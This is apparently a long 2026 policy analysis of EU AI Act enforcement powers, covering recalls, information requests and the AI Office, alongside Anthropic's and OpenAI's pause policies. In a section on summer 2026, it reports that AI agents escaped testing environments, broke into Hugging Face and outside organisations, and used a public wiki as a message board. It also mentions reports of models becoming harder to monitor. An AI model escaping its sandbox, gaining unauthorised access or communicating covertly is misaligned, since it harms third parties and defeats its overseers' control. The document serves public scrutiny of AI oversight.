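|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The authority needs sufficient reason to suspect a risk | None |
| Order to correct, withdraw or recall | The authority must find a breach of the Act | At most 15 working days for the company to act |
| National ban, restriction, withdrawal or recall | The authority must find the company's response inadequate | Follows the missed deadline |
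| Objections | Another state or the Commission must object, or the measure stands | 3 months, or 30 days |
| Decision under Article 81 | The Commission must decide whether the measure is justified | 6 months, or 60 days, from notification |

A company that resists could delay an EU-wide stop for nearly four months after authorities find a breach, or nearly seven if another state objects. These periods exclude the evaluation that precedes the finding, for which Article 79 sets no deadline. Until the EU-wide stop, the company could keep selling the system in states that had not yet acted, although it would be violating its duty to correct every copy.

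A system stays in use by default while it is being evaluated. Once a national authority bans it, the ban becomes permanent and extends to the whole EU unless another authority objects.

For high-risk systems, missing evidence can count against the company much earlier. "High-risk" is the Act's category for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification, where mistakes can seriously harm people. Under Article 16, the provider must demonstrate on request that the system meets the requirements, which include keeping technical documentation. If the supplier of the shop's cameras has no test results, it is already in breach, and the authority could order corrective action or withdrawal without first proving that the cameras accuse innocent visitors.

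### Risky systems that comply, and duties to act without an order

A high-risk system can meet every requirement and still be dangerous. A hospital's triage software, for instance, might pass its accuracy tests but regularly underestimate a rare disease that the tests barely covered. Article 82 lets the authority demand measures that remove the risk by a deadline it sets. The authority has to show that the system is dangerous, even if there is no breach. The Commission then reviews whether the national measure was justified.

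The product-law definition in Article 79 makes the strict wording of Article 82 more workable, because the company would only have to reduce the danger to a reasonable and acceptable level, though the authority still has to decide what that level is.

Article 20 also requires providers to act without waiting for an authority to intervene. A provider that has reason to believe its high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell its distributors and deployers. If the system also presents a risk, the provider must investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

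Article 26(5) is the closest thing in the Act to a strict cessation clause. If a deployer has reason to consider that a high-risk system may present a risk even when used according to its instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. "Reason to consider" and "may" set a low threshold. For the shop, this would be stricter than the harm condition in the Rite Aid order, which lets the company try to fix the problem first.

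But the shop itself would decide whether it had such a reason, and it would lose the use of its cameras if it decided that it did. Article 26(5) also sets no condition for restarting, so the shop could switch the cameras back on after a supplier update, a favourable test or a few quiet weeks, each weaker evidence than the last.

### Which powers apply now

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of this through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments published as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Most duties for high-risk AI will now apply from December 2, 2027, but those for high-risk AI built into products, such as machinery, that already have their own EU safety rules will apply from August 2, 2028. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms both dates.

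Articles 20 and 26(5) are among the postponed duties. Article 82 covers only high-risk systems, so it will have little practical use until those duties apply. Article 79 has applied since August 2, 2026, but an authority can only find a breach of rules that are already in force. Of the four grounds the EU AI Act lists for national measures, the two that matter today are prohibited practices and violations of the transparency rules, which require chatbots, for example, to disclose that they are not human.

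Since December 2, the prohibited practices have included AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. An authority could therefore now use Article 79 against a "nudification" app. If the provider ignored the order and no other state objected, the ban could cover the whole EU about seven weeks after the finding.

The shop's cameras, by contrast, use a kind of face matching that generally counts as high-risk biometric identification, so the Act's accuracy requirements will not bind the supplier until December 2027. Before then, an authority could not use even a very high error rate to establish a breach of those requirements. A data protection authority might still intervene under the EU's privacy law, as several have done with other AI systems.

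The delay may have a lasting effect because, under Article 111, most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin stay exempt until their design changes significantly. A supplier of AI cameras, for example, therefore has a reason to sell them before the deadline and avoid major redesigns afterwards, even if a redesign would make the cameras more accurate.

Many states were also slow to set up their side of the procedure. They had until August 2, 2025 to name their authorities and a single point of contact. Marcelin found that in March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 states. The list marks three of those eight, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as awaiting final adoption, and its entries for France and Germany are blank. A state with a blank entry may still have an authority, since the list covers contact points and the Commission checks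 notifications before publishing them. But people would have had trouble finding out where to report a dangerous system.

### From information requests to the recall of a model

The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, those powers apply from August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The powers range from document requests to recalls, and some require the Commission to show more than others do.

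| Power | What the Commission can do | Who has to show what |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Request documents and information | The provider must answer correctly and completely |
| Article 92 | Evaluate the model | The Commission needs a gap in its information or a systemic risk to investigate, and the provider must give access |
| Article 93 | Request measures against a systemic risk | The Commission's evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern" |
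| Article 93 | Request a restriction, withdrawal or recall | The Commission must consider it "necessary and appropriate" |
| Article 101 | Impose a fine | The Commission must find an intentional or negligent breach |

An information request does not require suspicion of wrongdoing by the provider. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a provider can be fined solely for failing to respond or for sending misleading answers. At this stage, the provider must therefore produce evidence but does not have to prove that its model is safe.

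If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also use these powers to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. Such an investigation may follow an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 outside experts described in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

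*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedural rules. The European Commission's evaluators may receive as much access as the provider's own employees, including access to the source code, the model weights and the servers that host the model. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which keeps the tests confidential and makes it harder for a company to train its model to do well on them. When choosing experts, the Commission must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous twelve months.

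Article 93 allows the Commission to request safety measures only if an evaluation has raised a serious concern, but it sets no such condition for a recall, which is far more drastic. EU law's general requirement of proportionality would probably impose a similar condition, since a court is unlikely to accept a recall on less evidence than a milder measure needs. Until a court rules on this, neither providers nor the Commission can know how much evidence a recall requires.

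Before requesting measures, the AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. It can reopen proceedings if the provider breaks them. Binding commitments resemble an FTC consent order, and they could be a better cessation clause than any in the Act because the provider could commit to a numerical threshold and a restart condition for its own model.

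The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing a recall that the Commission has requested. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. It generally has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Each investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court.

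In urgent cases, the Commission may order interim measures before opening proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and a breach is apparent at first sight. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The implementing regulation sets no maximum duration for such a ban and no condition for lifting it. A provider might challenge the power in court, because the two Articles on which the regulation rests concern evaluations and fines, not emergency bans.

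### What it would mean to recall a model

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The definitions also work well enough for models that providers run on their own servers. Withdrawal would mean accepting no new customers in the EU, and recall would mean cutting off the existing ones. The Commission could partly check compliance by sending requests to the model from accounts in several EU countries.

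Such a check would reveal little about the provider's other uses of the model. Article 93 concerns supply on the EU market, so the provider could still offer a recalled model to customers in the United States or use it for research inside the company. A European recall of a model that gives dangerous advice would protect people in Europe from receiving that advice directly, but it would offer much less protection against an agent that can attack European computers from a server in California.

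Businesses that had built products on the model would also have to replace it. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but advises software teams to prepare for one by making it easy to switch models. A court or the Commission could reasonably weigh the disruption to these businesses when deciding whether a recall is proportionate, which gives the most widely used models some protection for reasons unrelated to their safety.

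### AI systems supervised by the AI Office

The Digital Omnibus also moved supervision of some AI systems from national authorities to the AI Office. The office now supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. For example, the AI Office supervises OpenAI's ChatGPT because it runs on OpenAI's own models, while a national authority supervises a tutoring app that another company builds on the same models. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists several exceptions, including systems for law enforcement, border management and the courts.

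Under Article 75c of the amended Act, the AI Office must send the company preliminary findings before deciding that a system breaks the rules, and must explain which measures the Office is considering. Because the Office decides for the whole EU, it doesn't have to wait months for objections from other member states.

The Commission has drafted a separate implementing regulation for these cases. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the draft's rules on limitation periods and access to the file. But the institute, which campaigns for stricter AI safety rules, wants stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information, and equal treatment of the parties on time limits.

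Under the final regulation for models, a company accused of a breach may appoint outside lawyers and technical experts, who can normally read the Commission's whole file without redactions. They must keep it confidential, and the Commission can withhold documents in exceptional circumstances. But anyone who voluntarily submits documents thereby agrees to this access. An engineer who reports that a company ignored a failed safety test might worry about being identified from the documents, even if the company's managers never saw them.

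The time limits in that regulation are also uneven. A provider can ask for more time to answer, but an informant who objects to the disclosure of a confidential document gets one week. The institute welcomed the draft of the regulation for models in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, particularly for its legal certainty, so its later criticisms are meant to repair a procedure it supports. They matter because the Commission often cannot discover a breach without help from somebody inside the company.

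### What the Code of Practice requires

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not specify when a risk is too high. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, provides some of the detail. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. A provider that does not follow the code must show the Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means.

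A signatory must define risk tiers for each systemic risk in advance. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, such as how much it can help a novice carry out a cyberattack. The signatory then decides whether the model's risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that may fail.

If the risk is not acceptable, or soon will not be, the signatory must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary and add safeguards before proceeding. It must also meet a restart condition, which is to repeat the risk assessment and decide again whether the risk is acceptable.

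The code is also broader than a recall under Article 93, because it covers the development and use of a model as well as its supply. In principle, a signatory might have to stop testing an agent in its own laboratory. But the signatory sets the tiers, runs most of the tests and decides whether to stop. The Commission can check that decision through Articles 91 and 92, although it would need to know which model to ask about and have enough staff to evaluate it.

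An open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) makes a similar criticism. Its signatories, who include three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argue that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow its information requests with every further step necessary, up to removal from the market.

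### The first test

Two sets of incidents in summer 2026 tested these powers almost as soon as they took effect. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The evaluator METR later investigated the attack. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

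More reports about OpenAI's agents followed. According to Cornelißen, the company confirmed on September 5 that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. On September 11, researchers published details of a May attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The same day, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

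Cornelißen believes this was the first time the Commission publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. It was a reminder of a legal power, though, and Regnier did not name a model or a threshold for a recall. The Commission also declined to say when it had received OpenAI's report about the wiki. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and outsiders need that date to tell whether a company has complied.

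### Who received information requests, and when

Accounts of the Commission's information requests differ, probably because they describe more than one round. On August 26, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had sent its first requests that week. It asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluators and the monitoring of models in use, and separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

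Cornelißen says that "more than 30" providers received requests at the end of August, but does not separate the two sets. The more precise Euractiv figure means that far fewer than 30 companies may have had to answer questions about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, did not name any recipients, but told Euractiv that some providers had received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. Regnier said in September that the Commission was in close contact with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they may not have received requests in August.

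OpenAI and Anthropic had received information requests by October 14, according to Luca Bertuzzi's article for Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises the article and adds that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen mentioned the requests in a speech in Dublin the same day. But Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that she did not name the companies there either, and that the topics she listed match those of the August round.

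Uuk's newsletter of November 24 reports that the Commission had asked both companies for additional information. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The most likely sequence is therefore a general round in August, requests to OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October, and follow-up questions by late November. However, the last two rounds could be the same one, because the newsletter may be describing the October requests in more detail.

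### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

The AI Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act therefore "very clearly doesn't apply" to the incidents. He called it a stretch to treat an escaped agent as one that its developer had put into service.

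The definitions support him. Putting a system into service means supplying it to a deployer for first use, or using it oneself in the EU, for its intended purpose. Nobody supplied the escaped agents to anyone, and breaking into Hugging Face was not their intended purpose. The exemption does exclude testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to tests that a company plans outside the laboratory, so an accidental escape hardly fits.

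An unnamed Commission official interpreted the Act differently, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce it during testing but that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison gives a good reason for someone to have power over such incidents, but it does not show that the Act grants that power. The exemption depends on whether the model has reached the market, and an escape does not change that. The Commission has two better arguments. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the *development* of their models, as well as from their sale and use. That wording would mean little if everything that happened during development were exempt.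 Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter make the related point that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The other argument depends on dates, because the exemption covers only testing before a model reaches the EU market. Euronews reported that the incidents happened before the models were on the EU market. However, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that one of OpenAI's two models was its flagship, Sol. If EU customers could already use that version, the exemption would not cover the test. In September the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU.

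Scannell's reading is stronger if the model being tested had never been on sale and its provider had assessed its risks properly. The Commission's questions about risk assessment and security are well chosen, because the answers could show whether those conditions were met.

Even if the Commission wins the argument, a recall would be a poor remedy for these incidents. The agents were running in the companies' own tests, which would have continued even if every European customer had lost access. Binding commitments on how the companies isolate their tests and when they must halt them would address the danger more directly.

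### Staff and formal proceedings

The Commission has few people for this work. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In late July, Stan said the evaluation unit had 36. The figures may differ because they come from different dates or ways of counting, but both mean that about 40 people have to examine the most advanced models of every provider in the EU market. They can appoint outside experts, and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI by September 10.

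On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stanciuc's summary, the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent only information requests and was still assessing the replies.

Under the implementing regulation, formal proceedings are a step towards a possible fine. The Commission can evaluate a model or request a recall without opening them, so their timing is little indication of whether it intends to stop a model's use. As of early December, the Commission had not announced a breach by either company or requested the restriction, withdrawal or recall of any model.

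## AI companies' own policies to pause or hold back models

OpenAI had stopped some of its own work before the European Commission sent its first information requests in late August 2026. It had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and on August 7 it began restricting work on a new model, Astra, under a policy it had published the year before. If-then policies like this one can apply while a model is still in training, when the EU's recall powers hardly apply. But the company that writes the policy also judges whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, and it can change the policy.

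### How an if-then policy works

In a report on if-then commitments, Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, described the general form of these policies as a company's commitment to delay deployment or development if the required safeguards aren't ready.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this form to biological and chemical weapons, among other dangers. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI tests for this with questions about five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the release. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what an attacker could obtain after defeating the safeguards. If the model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must protect the weights against theft and may not release the model until safeguards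 against misuse "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model that reaches the higher "Critical" threshold, for unprecedented dangers, also needs sufficient safeguards during development.

A conditional promise requires little of a company until the condition is met. Karnofsky therefore hoped that people who disagreed about the size of the risk could still agree on when to pause, and that voluntary commitments would lead to regulation. He also foresaw that careful companies might keep their commitments while careless ones rushed ahead. To deal with this, he suggested an escape clause that would let a company stop following its policy if a developer without such a policy was close to building a more capable model.

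Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Eleven other companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI.

### Anthropic's original commitment to pause

The first RSP grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, for instance, includes classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests) and stronger protection for the model weights. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed Anthropic "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable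 levels.

This was an "unless" clause, like the stricter version of the fictional shop's clause. Anthropic tightened it further in October 2024 by requiring an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the dangerous thresholds. If the evidence was missing, the company could not assume that the model was safe.

However, the policy also had an escape clause in a footnote. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The much broader 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

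Anthropic also made smaller changes. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the main danger at that level. The reasoning is plausible, but the change made the standard easier to meet.

On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways in which it fell short of the RSP in the first year:

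- It completed a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced some of the specified test tasks without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage could have required.
- Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step.
- In one field, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy mentioned.

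The company judged that none of the four cases had made its models noticeably less safe. In three of them, its response included changing the policy. For example, it extended the three-month interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. The longer interval may well produce better tests, and few companies publish such a list. But if a company can relax a requirement after missing it, outsiders learn little from hearing that the company now complies.

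### The revision of February 2026

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. It said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own. The company published a report on sabotage risks anyway, as it had promised for models clearly more capable than the previous one.

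Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect. It dropped both the AI R&D-4 threshold and the commitment to pause. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The first group includes maintaining its ASL-3 protections and publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall danger from its models and explains its reasons for going ahead. Anthropic also publishes a safety roadmap, which it describes as a set of public goals and not hard commitments.

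The more demanding safeguards are now only recommendations. They include security strong enough to stop governments from stealing the weights, and a "strong argument" that a highly capable model will not make catastrophic harm much more likely. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. The change affects safeguards for future, more dangerous models, which were the main subject of the pause commitment.

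Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

Williams and Freund report another reason, which is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Any clause that lets a company judge whether its own trigger has been met creates this incentive, and harsher consequences strengthen it. The Opus 4.6 announcement shows how much room for judgement Anthropic had, though not that Anthropic misused it.

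A company can remove this incentive by weakening the consequence or by letting someone else judge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are adequate. But Anthropic applies little of this to itself. An outside review of a Risk Report is mandatory only if the report covers a model above a very high threshold and the public version leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of Anthropic's directors, requests one. Even then, the reviewer publishes an opinion but has no power to stop the company from proceeding.

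### Did Anthropic break a promise?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. He cites an older exchange in which someone complained that the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the passage committing the company to pause. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, recalls employees describing the RSP more than a dozen times as binding Anthropic to the mast, like Odysseus. He says this impression benefited the company and its staff by making work there more acceptable to people worried about AI.

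Karnofsky, who led the revision, denies that the change betrayed the original plan. He argues that a completely new kind of policy should be expected to change dramatically, and that in his own writing he had always included escape clauses and placed his hopes in regulation. He also doubts that many people made important decisions because of the pause commitment, since he has seen few specific examples. Hubinger maintains that his reply was about where the policy drew its lines, and that he never claimed those lines would not change.

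The escape clause is the best evidence for Anthropic because it shows that the commitment was never unconditional. But the clause does not cover what the company has now done. It applied only if someone else had passed a threshold, or was about to, without adequate safeguards. As Mowshowitz points out, the new policy allows Anthropic to pass the threshold first. Anthropic always kept the right to revise the policy, and that right does cover the change, but people have little reason to rely on a promise that its maker can cancel at any time. Both sides have a point, and the critics' is stronger when it comes to what employees told people outside the company.

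Some of the same critics nevertheless think the revision was a good idea. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wants the company held accountable for having made the promise. Mowshowitz prefers an open change to quietly breaking the policy on the day of a release. Sam Bowman of Anthropic admits that the company misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by 2026, but argues that the new commitments still carry some weight because outsiders can verify more of them.

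Williams and Freund viewed the revision negatively at first but became more positive. They compare three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the commitment and paused when necessary, at the risk of falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk even if they added a lot. The third option, which they consider the best, was to drop the commitment and explain why. But they worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing anything like the Risk Reports. They list commitments that Anthropic could easily have made whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

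Their comparison omits a pause of limited length. A company that promised to stop for up to two months, for example, would risk much less of its lead than one that promised to stop until it had solved a problem nobody yet knows how to solve. Karnofsky believes that the highest security standards, which are meant to resist the most capable governments, are currently impossible to meet. A company required to pause until it met them could therefore be stopped for years, and Anthropic was never likely to accept that. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic will accept any long and costly pause, but has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it does.

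### The current policies of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's policy still contains two duties to delay, both for "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because AI has automated much of the research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

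Doubling the pace means achieving two years of progress in one, which is more than it may sound. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, so their combined effect grows by a factor of

3 × 3 = 9.

At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. In July 2026, Anthropic also clarified that the pace does not count as doubled if AI only offsets a slowdown that has other causes. In that case, AI could be doing a large share of the research without crossing the threshold in this way.

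If Anthropic has such a model, its duties depend on its evidence about competitors. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

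Under OpenAI's framework, the company must hold back a dangerous model until its safeguards are sufficient. It may relax those safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change publicly, find that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

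The table shows what each policy requires when a company has a highly capable model and can't yet show that the risk is contained.

| What the company knows about its rivals | Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None will soon have a comparable model | Pause | Delay while the lead lasts | Hold the model back |
| All with a comparable model have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until it matches them | Hold the model back |
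| One has released a comparable model with weak safeguards | May lower its safeguards | No duty to delay | May lower its safeguards, within limits |
| Too little to tell | Pause | No duty to delay | Hold the model back |

The bottom row probably matters most, because companies seldom know much about each other's unreleased models. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. If a company doesn't know what its rivals have, OpenAI's duty stays in place but Anthropic's never begins. Anthropic may still pause voluntarily, and it says in its policy that it would "strongly consider" doing so in other cases. This is only a statement of intention, and an outsider could not show that the company had failed to consider a pause.

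The two companies also divide the decision differently:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates |
| Who can intervene | The board and the trust must approve if the case depends largely on rivals' models being dangerous too | The board can reverse the decision |
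| What outsiders learn | Redacted Risk Reports, and a yearly outside review of whether the company followed its procedures | Test results and reasons for major releases, with redactions |
| Must it withdraw a released model that proves unsafe? | No such duty | No such duty, but it must review its safeguards if they seem not to work |

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership appoints its members and can decide without it. Anthropic's approval rule is useful because the board and the trust have to take responsibility when the company argues that other companies' models are just as dangerous, which is the argument a company under competitive pressure is most likely to use. In all other cases, they hear of the decision only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made it.

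Neither policy requires the company to withdraw a model it has already released. The EU's Code of Practice does, so the code protects customers in Europe more than the company's own policy does, even though the company decides in both cases.

### OpenAI's halt clause and Astra

The cybersecurity section of OpenAI's framework contains one of the plainest stop clauses in any company's policy. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

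On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

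OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reports that after the Hugging Face incident the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for successful outputs. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at publication. Many other Astra tasks also remained paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. If the new monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

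The large run restarted on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first announcement.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks |
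| August 7 | Announced that Astra might be Critical and paused work below the new security standard |
| August 18 | Kept its largest run and many Astra tasks on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted the largest run |
| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient |
| September 3 | Released Astra |

OpenAI slowed the development of Astra but did not halt it. Whether this broke the clause depends on its wording, which covers models that have reached the Critical threshold. Until September 1, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached it. A clause requiring a halt unless OpenAI could rule this out would have applied as soon as the doubt arose. For models that OpenAI only expects to become Critical, the framework requires extra safeguards during development, which OpenAI did introduce.

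The duty to halt also ends once OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards. On its own, this clause would let the company resume work as soon as it wrote down a standard, but the framework elsewhere requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risks during development. OpenAI still judges when the safeguards are sufficient, so it has a reasonable case that it complied. Even so, anyone who expected "halt further development" to stop all work on such a model would have been wrong.

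In 2025 OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On August 18 it was still planning the revision, though Astra may already have reached that level. OpenAI was therefore working out what a Critical model required while possibly developing one, which an if-then policy is meant to prevent.

OpenAI links the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra played no part. The framework contains no duty to stop after an incident. Without the incident, the company might have paused less in August, whatever the framework required. A trigger based on incidents would be a useful addition to such policies, since whether a break-in happened is much harder to dispute than whether a model has reached a threshold.

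OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research", and monitoring uses additional computing power equal to roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. But the account of which runs stopped, and for how long, comes from OpenAI. It arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test what Astra could do, but those tests do not confirm that a training run had stopped.

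Nor does the framework set a pass mark for the safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from 2025, concluded that it wasn't much of a commitment, because the sections on safeguards generally do not specify how certain the company must be that they work. Astra shows why this matters. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed is

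1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%.

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitoring to catch what the model does not refuse, so the true risk should be lower. It may be low enough, but the framework gives no number to compare it with, so the company's own opinion determines what "sufficiently minimize" means.

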